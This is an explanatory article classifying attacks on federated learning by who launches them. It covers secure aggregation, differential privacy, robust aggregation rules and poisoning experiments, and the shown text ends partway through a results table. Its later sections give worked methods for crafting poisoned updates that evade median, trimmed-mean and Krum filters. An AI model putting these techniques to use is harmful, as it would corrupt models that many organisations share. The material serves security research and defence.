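# Attacks on federated learning, classified by who launches them: the aggregator or the participants

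## How federated learning works and what each party can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without requiring them to hand the data over. Each owner, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model. A central server, the aggregator, combines the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is private. By 2019 Google was using the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). By then, researchers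 had also described uses in drug discovery, reinsurance and medical records.

Both the aggregator and the participants can attack federated learning, even though the data stays with its owners. Each update carries traces of the data behind it, which an aggregator can exploit. Because the aggregator never sees that data, it has trouble telling harmful updates from honest ones. What each side can achieve depends on what it receives and sends.

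### A training round

Avent and colleagues give a template for a training round with five steps. The aggregator first selects participants from those that qualify; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The aggregator then sends the selected participants the current global model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The aggregator combines the updates, perhaps leaving out stragglers once enough devices have reported. It then applies the result to the global model. The aggregator selects participants again for the next round.

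The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. In round $t$, participant $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$, trains on its $n_k$ examples and arrives at its own model $w_{t+1}^k$. The aggregator averages these models, giving each a weight in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

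Here $n$ is the number of examples that the round's participants hold between them, and $\Delta_k$ is the update.

Suppose three participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One model parameter is currently 2.0. Training moves it to 5.0 at the first participant, 1.0 at the second and 2.5 at the third, so the updates are +3.0, −1.0 and +0.5. The weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the new global value is 2.3. An unweighted mean would have given 2.83, because the participant with the least data would have counted as much as the one with the most. A real model repeats this sum for millions or billions of parameters. The rule includes no limit on the size of an update and no check on the example count a participant reports, so a single participant can steer the average.

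The amount of local training behind an update varies. In the simplest version, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each participant computes one gradient (the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error fastest) over all its data, and the aggregator takes one step against the average gradient. In federated averaging proper, a participant makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples, or $E n_k / B$ steps. The participant with 600 examples would take 300 steps if it made five passes in batches of ten. Its update would be the net change in the parameters after all 300 steps, which is much less directly related to any one example than a single gradient is. The extra local work was meant to save bandwidth, and in McMahan and colleagues' experiments it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

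Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly, but when they started from the same random parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated learning provides this common starting point by sending out the global model at the start of each round.

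Participants' data usually differ. People write different messages, and some type far more than others. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". Because honest updates differ from one another as a result, a dishonest one stands out less.

### Many devices or a few organisations

In a *cross-device* federation the participants are phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them selected per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The aggregator does not address devices by name, and 5% or more of those selected drop out of a round. In a *cross-silo* federation the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between two and a hundred. They have known identities, are almost always available and can take part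 in every round. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) makes much the same distinction.

The two settings differ greatly in how often an attacker can take part. If the aggregator selects 1,000 phones per round at random from ten million, a given phone takes part an average of 0.1 times over 1,000 rounds, so an attacker who controls one phone will probably never send an update. A dishonest hospital in a federation of ten contributes to every round and can use what it learned in earlier rounds.

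The attacks in the following sections concern *horizontal* federated learning, in which participants hold the same features for different people. Hospitals do this when each records the same measurements for its own patients. In *vertical* federated learning, participants hold different features for the same people, as a bank and a shop in one city might for their common customers. Participants in the vertical case exchange intermediate results of the computation instead of model parameters.

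### What each party can observe and change

The table below combines the threat models of Avent and colleagues with the adversarial roles listed in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It describes a federation without extra protection.

| Party | Can observe | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The global model in each round it joins; its own data and update | Its training data, its training settings and the update it returns |
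| Aggregator | Every update in every round; every version of the global model | Who takes part, how the updates combine, and the model that goes out |
| Eavesdropper | Models and updates on their way between the two, if the connection is unencrypted | Nothing, unless it can also alter messages |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers to chosen inputs; its parameters too, with full control of a device that stores it | Only the inputs |

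A participant never receives another participant's update, but it can infer something about the others' updates from the global model. If it receives the model in two successive rounds, it can subtract the first from the second to get the weighted sum of the round's updates, then subtract its own contribution. In a federation of a thousand phones, the remainder combines 999 other updates and reveals little about any one of them, but in a federation of three hospitals it combines the updates of only two competitors.

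The roles also overlap. A phone that helps train a keyboard model later runs the finished one, so an attacker with full control of the phone can see what it receives in both roles. Another group, engineers and analysts, may see several versions of a model trained with different settings.

Security analyses classify each of these parties by whether it follows the protocol. An *honest-but-curious* party follows it but tries to learn private information from what it sees. An honest-but-curious aggregator, for example, averages the updates correctly but also studies a copy of them, which the participants cannot detect. A *malicious* party departs from the protocol to reach its goal, so a party that poisons the model is malicious by definition. A malicious aggregator might send a participant a model designed to make its update reveal more private information.

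*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) considers two intermediate kinds of aggregator. The first behaves properly except that it lies about which participants have dropped out. The second can also read the memory of a limited number of participants.

### Secure aggregation

Federated averaging requires only two sums: the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its participant's example count, and the total number of examples. *Secure aggregation* is cryptography that lets the aggregator learn these sums without learning any participant's contribution to them. With a keyboard model, for example, the aggregator might then learn that someone in the group had typed a certain word, but not who.

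Participants can hide their updates from the aggregator by adding masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose one participant's update is 3 and another's is 5, and they privately agree on a random number, say 7. The first adds it and sends 10; the second subtracts it and sends −2. The aggregator adds 10 and −2 and gets 8, the correct sum, because the 7s cancel. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number (if that number is 100, −2 becomes 98), so a masked value on its own looks like a random number. Every pair of participants shares its own mask, with one random number for each parameter. In practice the group must have more than two participants, because with only two, a participant who knows the sum can subtract its own update to find the other's.

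The scheme must also handle phones that lose their connections. If the second participant disconnects after agreeing on the mask, the aggregator is left with 10 and cannot remove the 7. To solve this, each participant splits its secrets into shares and distributes them among the others. A set number of shares rebuilds a secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing. The remaining participants can then help the aggregator remove the leftover masks. But the aggregator could falsely declare a participant missing, collect the shares and remove the masks from an update it had received. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask. For any one participant, the others release shares of either the paired masks or the private mask, never both.

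The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret depends on how badly the aggregator may behave. It must exceed half the participants for an honest-but-curious aggregator, two thirds for one that lies about dropouts, and four fifths for one that can also read some participants' memory. Masking increases bandwidth use moderately. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

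*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that also protects the updates from a malicious aggregator. It requires an extra round of messages and a public register of participants' keys. Without the register, an aggregator could fill the group with invented participants and subtract their known contributions from the sum.

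It is uncertain how widely operators use any of this. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation. It lists nine platforms, five of them without secure aggregation, but two of those five are only research simulators. Of the seven that can run real deployments, four offer secure aggregation and the other three offer homomorphic encryption, a different technique for computing on data that stays encrypted. The list does not show whether operators turn these features on.

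### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides the terms of a sum, while the sum itself, and the model that comes out of it, may still give something away about a person. *Differential privacy* limits this with random noise. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

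$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. If $\delta$ is zero and an outcome has a 10% chance without someone's data, its chance with the data is at most about 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is nearly 3,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The term $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability with the data may exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability without it.

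What the guarantee protects depends on how "adjacent" is defined. If $D$ and $D'$ differ by one record, an observer can hardly tell whether one particular record, such as a message, was in the training data. If they differ by everything that one participant holds, the algorithm protects the participant, which is a stronger guarantee because a participant usually has many records. Protecting each message separately does little for someone who typed the same address in 200 messages. In a federation of hospitals, however, protecting the participant means hiding whether a whole hospital took part, which takes far more noise than hiding one patient's record and may be more than the patient needs.

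To achieve the guarantee in federated learning, someone first clips each update, that is, shrinks it if it exceeds a maximum size, so that no participant can shift the sum by more than a known amount. Then someone adds noise large enough to cover a shift of that amount. Who does this decides whom it protects against:

- If the aggregator adds the noise (*central* differential privacy), the participants are protected from one another and from users of the finished model, but they must trust the aggregator, which has seen the updates without noise.
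- If each participant adds noise before sending (*local*), they need not trust the aggregator. The noise adds up across participants and accuracy suffers; Avent and colleagues note that deployments of this kind have relied on very large numbers of reports, up to a billion at Snap.
- In the *distributed* version each participant adds a little noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so that the aggregator sees only a sum with about as much noise as a trusted aggregator would have added.

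### Fine-tuning a language model

Few participants could help train a large language model from scratch, so federations mostly fine-tune an existing one, according to *Federated Large Language Models* (2025). They often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3, and $r = 4$, this leaves about 98,000 numbers to train instead of 151 million. *LoRA* reports that the method cut the stored result of fine-tuning GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In the federated version, each participant trains its own $A_k$ and $B_k$ and sends only those. The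 aggregator averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, which *FraQ* (2026) describes as inexact because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. If one participant has $B = 1$ and $A = 3$ and another has $B = 3$ and $A = 1$, each product is 3, but the averages are 2 and 2, so the model changes by 4. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), this error compounds over the rounds and grows as the participants' data become less alike. An attacker on either side would read or alter $A_k$ and $B_k$, since participants never send an update for the full weight matrix.

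## Classifying attacks by who launches them and what they want

An attack on federated learning is easier to understand and stop when we know who launches it, what they want and whether they depart from the protocol. Researchers have classified these attacks many times. In *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) counted twelve surveys among the 130 papers their searches returned. The classifications differ enough that the same attack can be listed under "privacy" in one and "performance" in another.

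### Position, goal and conduct

Abad and colleagues call the participants and the aggregator insiders, and everyone else an outsider. Outsiders include eavesdroppers, users of the finished model and people who supply data. A data supplier can attack without ever contacting the federation, by putting a doctored image online and waiting for participants to collect it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also covers suppliers of model components, who can add malicious code.

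The aggregator can also collude with participants and pool what they know. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from collusion among participants alone. Collusion among participants counts as a participant attack because the colluders have the same kind of access as a single participant, only more of it. Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under several false identities, count as participant attacks for the same reason.

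Many papers instead classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker can inspect the model, a black-box attacker can only query it, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. In federated learning, these labels add little to what the attacker's position already tells us, and researchers apply them inconsistently. Abad and colleagues call most attacks white-box because participants hold the model. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual case grey-box. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues instead list what each party holds. On their list, the aggregator knows the updates, who took part in each round, and which categories of example each participant has.

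Such a list also helps identify attacks that rely on unrealistic assumptions. In the Gaussian attack, for instance, a participant draws a false update at random from the distribution of the other participants' updates, but it would not normally receive those updates. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume that a participant knows how the aggregator combines updates.

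For goals, Vassilev and colleagues use three headings:

- **Availability:** the attacker keeps other people from getting reliable service, for example by ruining the model's accuracy across the board.
- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker.
- **Privacy:** the attacker extracts restricted information, such as details of the training data.

Poisoning, which means corrupting the model during training, can serve either of the first two goals. Vassilev and colleagues class untargeted poisoning, which lowers accuracy across all inputs, as an attack on availability, and backdoors as attacks on integrity. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger. If a road-sign classifier is right 95% of the time, untargeted poisoning might reduce that to 60%, which its operator would notice in routine testing. A backdoor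 could leave accuracy at 95% and still make the classifier misread any stop sign with a certain sticker on it. The boundary is less clear when accuracy drops only to 90%, since the model remains usable. Abad and colleagues assign poisoning to both integrity and availability.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use "passive" to mean honest-but-curious and "active" to mean malicious. Li and colleagues reject both terms, arguing that they describe stages of a federation's life and not attackers, because a participant can alter its model however it likes during training but can only use the application before and after. The terms do describe attackers poorly, since one aggregator can study updates in one round and tamper with the model in the next, but they still describe attacks. Within a single round, a participant can either return an honest update and study the global model or return a false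 update. The distinction also affects protection; for instance, the secure aggregation scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues needs an extra round of messages to protect updates from a malicious aggregator.

Attacks on availability and integrity are always active, because an attacker cannot damage a model by only observing it. Only privacy attacks need separate passive and active columns.

The classification leaves out technique because one technique can serve several goals. For example, an attacker can use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate someone's private data or to produce poisoned data. A GAN is a pair of networks in which one learns to produce samples that the other cannot distinguish from real ones.

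| Position | Availability | Integrity | Privacy, passive | Privacy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reverse attack: returning an update with its sign flipped | Model replacement: enlarging a backdoored update until it displaces the global model | Membership inference: working out from the global model whether a record was in the training data | GAN attack: inducing another participant to reveal more about its data |
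| Aggregator | Sending out a damaged model* | Planting a backdoor in the global model* | Gradient inversion: reconstructing training examples from an update | Client isolation: withholding the global model from one participant so that its own model memorises more |
| Aggregator and participant together | Selecting a known poisoner in every round* | Letting a backdoored update past the aggregator's checks* | Subtracting the participant's update from a securely aggregated sum | GAN-assisted membership inference: using imitation records to improve the guess |
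| Outsider | Denial of service: flooding the aggregator with traffic | Evasion: altering an input slightly so that the finished model misclassifies it | Eavesdropping on unencrypted updates | Man-in-the-middle attack: posing as the intended recipient of an update |
| Data supplier | Clean-label availability poisoning: adding noise to correctly labelled examples | Clean-label targeted poisoning: supplying examples that look correct but teach a chosen error | None, since the supplier receives nothing | Property inference aided by poisoning: supplying data that helps to expose a fact about the whole training set |

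An asterisk marks an entry derived from the party's powers rather than from a published attack. A data supplier who attempts property inference must also be able to query the finished model.

Some participants misbehave without pursuing any of the three goals. A free-rider makes up its updates to collect the finished model, or a payment, without doing the training. Abad and colleagues count this as an attack on availability because the made-up updates lower the model's quality, although the free-rider does not want that and would presumably prefer a good model. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by calling free-riding "promise breaking". Participants can also hide messages to one another in their updates and read them from the global model. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues class this as model poisoning, which means altering the update itself, although these participants do not want to damage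 the model.

### Hasan's five classes

*Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2023) divides attacks into poisoning, backdoor, membership inference, GAN-based and "differential privacy" attacks. These classes use different criteria. Membership inference is an attacker's goal, poisoning is a method, and a backdoor is one result that poisoning can achieve. A GAN is a tool, and differential privacy is a protection. An attack in which a participant used a GAN to make poisoned images that planted a backdoor would fall into three of the five classes.

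The confusion is clearest in the GAN class. Hasan's introduction illustrates the class with a paper about poisoning, but the section on it is about stealing another participant's data.

In the abstract, Hasan promises to categorise attacks by the aggregator and attacks by participants, but the body of the paper hardly does so. Only one heading, "Attacks on Client Edge", refers to position, and it covers an attack by one participant on another. Hasan describes no attack by an aggregator. Gradient inversion, which exploits the aggregator's view of individual updates, has no class of its own. Large language models also appear in the abstract and introduction, but not in the rest of the paper.

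The "differential privacy" class mostly describes a defence. Hasan defines it as attempts to detect particular records, or learn other sensitive information, from updates that already contain protective noise. Those are ordinary privacy attacks on a protected system, and a taxonomy could record the protection separately. Hasan then explains at greater length how noise protects participants and how researchers combine it with cryptography, and lists differential privacy among the remedies for differential privacy attacks.

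Hasan also reports a small experiment with 15 participants who train a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. In each round, the malicious participants upload either the opposite of their true parameter values or random numbers between −1 and 1. Performance gets worse as the number of malicious participants grows, until the system fails. This is model poisoning, because the attackers falsify the parameters and leave their training data alone, although Hasan presents it as data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data. In the table above, it is an attack by participants on availability.

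### How other taxonomies divide the attacks

Rodríguez-Barroso et al., Li et al. and Raj et al. first divide attacks into those that harm the model and those that expose data. Abad et al. and Vassilev et al. divide them by three goals: compromising integrity, availability or privacy (which Abad et al. call "confidentiality"). The choice makes little difference by itself, because those who start with two groups usually go on to separate targeted from untargeted attacks on the model, which recovers most of the distinction between integrity and availability.

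How a taxonomy handles attacks that fit several classes matters more. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe each attack on the model by four independent criteria: when it happens, what the attacker wants, what the attacker corrupts and how often. A backdoor that a participant plants with one false update during training can be described by all four, so it needs no class of its own. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning separately under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. Either method would have avoided the overlaps in Hasan's taxonomy.

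Li and colleagues organise their survey by the stages of federated learning, from choosing participants to releasing the model. The stage largely determines who the attacker is, because the aggregator acts when it sends out the model and combines updates, participants act during local training, and users act after release. The survey therefore covers misconduct that a study of training alone would miss. For instance, an applicant may exaggerate its computing power to be selected, or a participant may claim a larger reward by overstating the resources it used.

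The scheme fits evasion attacks less well. In these attacks, someone alters an input to fool the finished model. Li and colleagues list evasion among the threats to the model's usefulness in their overview table, but discuss it in their chapter on privacy. Abad and colleagues classify it under integrity, as do Vassilev and colleagues. That seems right, because the attacker makes the model give a wrong answer but learns nothing about anyone's data.

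The word "inference" causes a problem in Abad and colleagues' classification because it can mean either running a finished model or deducing private information. They place membership inference in a chapter on attacks at "inference time", after training, but they also describe active versions in which the attacker interferes with local training while it is under way.

Researchers differ on whether attacks by outsiders fall within the subject. Raj and colleagues include denial of service and interference with the connection between aggregator and participants. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. An operator has to deal with all of these attacks, but denial of service exploits nothing particular to machine learning.

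### The missing malicious aggregator

Raj and colleagues list the aggregator's powers in one table, including the power to manipulate the global model's parameters and to attack the aggregation step. Another table, which matches classes of attack to the parties that can carry them out, marks targeted and untargeted attacks as possible for participants only. The two tables are hard to reconcile. A participant whose weight in the average is 0.1 moves a parameter by a tenth of the change it sends, while the aggregator calculates the new value itself and can set it to any number. Raj and colleagues note that the aggregator has no access to the training data. That would make a backdoor less convenient to build, but an aggregator could train one on data collected elsewhere, and it would need no data to ruin the model's accuracy.

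The NIST taxonomy has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues attribute model poisoning in federated learning to compromised participants whose updates the server combines. They concentrate on privacy attacks against deployed models, so they don't cover an aggregator that reads updates during training.

The likely reason for these omissions is that researchers usually trust the aggregator. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues explain that most defences run on the server because experts control it, whereas participants are independent and inaccessible. Li and colleagues observe that defences against poisoning generally assume an honest server. This assumption is reasonable when the operator owns the model and wants it to work. It fails if an intruder takes over the server, a possibility Li and colleagues mention, because the intruder would then control the defences too. For example, the intruder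 could switch off robust aggregation, a common defence that limits the influence of outliers when combining updates.

### Attacks that fit more than one category

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe a two-stage attack. A participant first behaves normally while it trains a GAN to imitate the other participants' data. It then turns the imitations into poisoned examples and sends enlarged updates to corrupt the global model. The first stage is a passive privacy attack, because the participant follows the protocol while learning about the others' data. The second is an active attack on integrity or availability, depending on the damage intended. Recording both stages makes sense because a defence that rejected the poisoned updates would act only after the attacker had learned what the other participants' data looked like.

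Participants can also use poisoning to extract private information. In another GAN attack that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe, the participant mislabels its generated images so that the victim's later updates reveal more about the real ones. This is data poisoning, but its goal is to breach privacy, so it belongs in the participant's last column. The same survey describes a version in which the aggregator runs the GAN, so the attacker and the goal cannot be inferred from the label "GAN-based".

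Collusion between the aggregator and one participant may deserve its own category, depending on what the two can do together that neither could do alone. Without secure aggregation, the aggregator already sees every update, so a participant that hands over its own update adds nothing. When secure aggregation lets the aggregator see only the sum of the updates, colluding helps somewhat, because the aggregator can subtract the accomplice's update from that sum. In a federation of three hospitals, this leaves the combined update of the other two, and the aggregator would need a second accomplice to separate them.

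The accomplice could have done much the same subtraction alone by comparing successive global models, but the aggregator gives it better information. If the aggregator adds noise to the sum for differential privacy, for instance, the aggregator sees the sum without the noise, while the accomplice sees only the noisy result. The aggregator can also put the accomplice in a small group, although that would make the attack active.

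Raj and colleagues classify collusion between the aggregator and participants as data poisoning, even though they say the colluders may want information. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat it as a privacy attack on the remaining participants, which fits the hospital example better. Collusion is less useful for damaging the model, since the aggregator can do that alone. A colluding participant might still take the blame or supply suitable training data for a backdoor.

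An honest participant can send a harmful update if someone else has poisoned its training data. Abad and colleagues describe how an attacker can place an example online and wait for others to collect and label it. In a *clean-label* attack the label is correct, so even an expert who checks the example sees nothing wrong. The participant is not malicious, since it trains as instructed and returns the true result. The attacker is the supplier of the data, and the attack belongs under integrity or availability, depending on how the example changes the model's behavior.

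Counting every harmful update as a participant's attack would lead operators to choose the wrong remedies. Checking participants' identities does not help when they are who they claim to be. Abad and colleagues consider data poisoning fairly weak in federated learning because honest updates dilute it, but this assumes that most participants have clean data. If every hospital in a federation downloads the same poisoned public dataset, there may be few clean updates left to dilute the poisoned ones, and a rule that discards outliers might discard the clean updates.

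Having participants clean their own data before training is a more promising remedy when the poison comes from a supplier. Li and colleagues object that this scheme relies on the participants being trustworthy, which they are in this case. They also have good reason to look for the poison.

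## Participants who degrade the shared model

In untargeted poisoning, also called a Byzantine attack, a participant corrupts its training data or falsifies its update to lower the model's overall accuracy or keep training from converging. A company might do this to a competitor's federation, for example. Crude attacks are easy to carry out and fairly easy to filter out, but more careful attackers send updates that resemble honest ones and often get past the filters.

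### Label flipping

The simplest attack is for a participant to mislabel its training data and then train exactly as instructed. If $\pi$ is the attacker's relabelling and $\ell$ the model's usual error measure, the attacker minimises $\sum \ell(w; x, \pi(y))$ over its examples $(x, y)$ instead of $\sum \ell(w; x, y)$. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and does not have to change the software. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the mislabelling need not be subtle, because the aggregator never sees the data.

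Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at random among 50 participants. Five participants trained in each of 200 rounds, and the malicious ones labelled their photographs of dogs as cats. With 10% of participants malicious, the share of dogs that the final model recognised fell by about 8 percentage points. With 30% malicious, the model recognised only 19.7% of dogs, and with 40% it recognised none. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. That is less than the drop of about seven points expected from misclassifying every dog, probably because a model that labels all dogs as cats also recognises more of the cats.

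Tolpegin and colleagues call their attack targeted because it damages one class and spares the rest. An untargeted version relabels everything. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) reversed the order of the labels, so that a handwritten 0 was labeled 9 and a 1 was labeled 8. When 20 of the 100 participants did this and the aggregator used a filter called the trimmed mean, the error rate of a digit-recognition network rose from 6% to 7%.

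Even optimised poisoned data did less damage than falsified updates. Fang and colleagues used ten days of computing on a graphics card to optimise 240 poisoned examples for a simpler digit classifier. Under plain averaging, these examples raised the error rate from 10% to 15%. When the same number of attackers falsified their updates directly, the error rate reached 54%. Poisoned data affects an update only through ordinary training, which cannot produce every harmful update an attacker might want to send.

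### Reversed and enlarged updates

An attacker who writes its own update can reverse the honest one. Suppose nine of ten participants each send the number 1.0. If the tenth sends −1.0, the mean is 0.8 and the model learns a little more slowly. If it enlarges its reversed update to −20, the mean becomes −1.1 and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

A single attacker can defeat plain averaging. It can make the mean of $m$ updates equal any target $T$ by sending $mT$ minus the sum of the other updates. It has to guess that sum, but even with a poor guess it can ruin the model by sending a large enough update.

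The median of the same ten updates is 1.0. The attacker could send −20 or −20 million and the median would not move.

### Robust aggregation rules

The median is one of several robust aggregation rules. Let $m$ participants send updates in a round, with at most $c$ of them malicious, and let $\Delta_{k,j}$ be the $j$-th number in participant $k$'s update.

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

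$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{m,j}\}$$

The *trimmed mean* sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest, and averages the others. If $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{m-2\beta} \sum_{i=\beta+1}^{m-\beta} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

With $\beta = 1$, it drops the −20 and one of the 1.0s from the example above and returns 1.0.

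*Krum* compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours $N_k$, and uses the update with the lowest score as the result for the round:

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_l \rVert^2$$

In the example, with $c = 1$, each honest update is at distance 0 from its seven nearest neighbours, so it scores 0. The attacker's update is at distance 21 from its seven nearest neighbours, so it scores 7 × 21² = 3,087.

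Krum can select an update that matches its neighbours in almost all of a million parameters but has one very wrong value, because a single parameter adds little to the total distance. *Bulyan* addresses this by running Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates and then applying a form of trimmed mean to that set.

| Rule | Condition on the number of attackers | Most attackers among 100 participants |
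|---|---|---|
| Mean | None tolerated | 0 |
| Median | $c < m/2$ | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $c \le \beta < m/2$ | 49 |
| Krum | $c < (m-2)/2$ | 48 |
| Bulyan | $c \le (m-3)/4$ | 24 |

These limits are weaker than they seem. For the median and the trimmed mean, the theory bounds the error only for models whose error surface has a single valley, which excludes neural networks. Fang and colleagues note that the bounds hold only up to an unstated constant, so a model can satisfy them and still be useless in practice. The operator must also guess $c$ in advance to set up Krum or the trimmed mean.

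Robust rules reduce accuracy somewhat even when nobody attacks, because they discard some of the information honest participants send. On Fang and colleagues' digit-recognition network, the error rate was 4% with the mean, 6% with the median or trimmed mean, and 11% with Krum, which keeps only one participant's update per round.

### Updates that stay close to honest ones

An attacker can avoid detection by sending an update that falls within the spread of honest updates. Suppose seven honest participants send −1.0, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, which average 1.0. Three attackers each send −1.0, the same value as one of the honest participants. The table compares the outcome with a case in which all seven honest participants send exactly 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values, and Krum is configured for three attackers.

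| Rule | Result if honest updates are all 1.0 | Result if honest updates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Krum | 1.0 | −1.0 |

All three robust rules ignore the attackers when the honest participants agree, but do worse than the plain mean when the honest participants differ, even though three attackers in ten is within the rules' limits. Krum does worst because four identical values form a tight cluster, which it wrongly treats as a consensus.

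In Fang and colleagues' experiments, error rates under attack generally rose as participants' data became less alike, although error rates without an attack rose too. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between participants as a proxy for an attacker's capability. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, also warn that differences in participants' data make poisoning more dangerous.

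Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far an attacker can push each parameter before a robust rule discards the value. They assume that the honest values of parameter $j$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Every attacker sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with $z$ as large as possible while a few honest participants still lie further out. Those few, together with the attackers, form a majority, so the median lands on the attackers' value. The attackers need $s = \lfloor m/2 + 1 \rfloor - c$ such participants and choose

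$$z_{\max} = \max\{z : \Phi(z) < (m-s)/m\}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, $s = 2$ and $z_{\max} = 1.75$. This is slightly optimistic for the attackers, because only 26 of the 50 are honest and on average about one of them would lie that far out. The median would then fall between the attackers' value and the nearest honest value below it, which is almost as harmful.

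The attackers do not need to see anyone else's update, because they first train honestly on their own data and estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the results.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% of participants malicious and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, their small network reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut that by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and only 28% under plain averaging, where the honest majority diluted the shift. The participants held random slices of the same dataset, so even the ordinary variation between similar participants was enough for the attack to work. An operator still cannot go back to plain averaging, because one attacker could then send an enormous update while the others sent subtle ones.

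Fang and colleagues set out to push the model as far as possible in the wrong direction. Let $w$ be the model that the aggregator would have produced without the attack, $w'$ the model it produces with it, and $s$ a list of +1s and −1s recording whether each parameter was about to rise or fall. The attackers choose their updates to solve

$$\max\; s^{T}(w - w')$$

The attackers' method depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, one attacker sends $w_t - \lambda s$, where $w_t$ is the current global model and $s$ gives the direction, $+1$ or $-1$, in which each parameter would move without the attack. This moves every parameter the opposite way by the same amount $\lambda$. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would select the result. The other attackers send near-copies so that the false update has close neighbours. Against the median and the trimmed mean,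 the attackers send values slightly beyond the most extreme honest ones, on the side opposite to the direction in which each parameter would otherwise move.

The table gives error rates for the digit-recognition network with 20 attackers among 100 participants. The attackers knew the rule but saw only their own data and updates.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Optimised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
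| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
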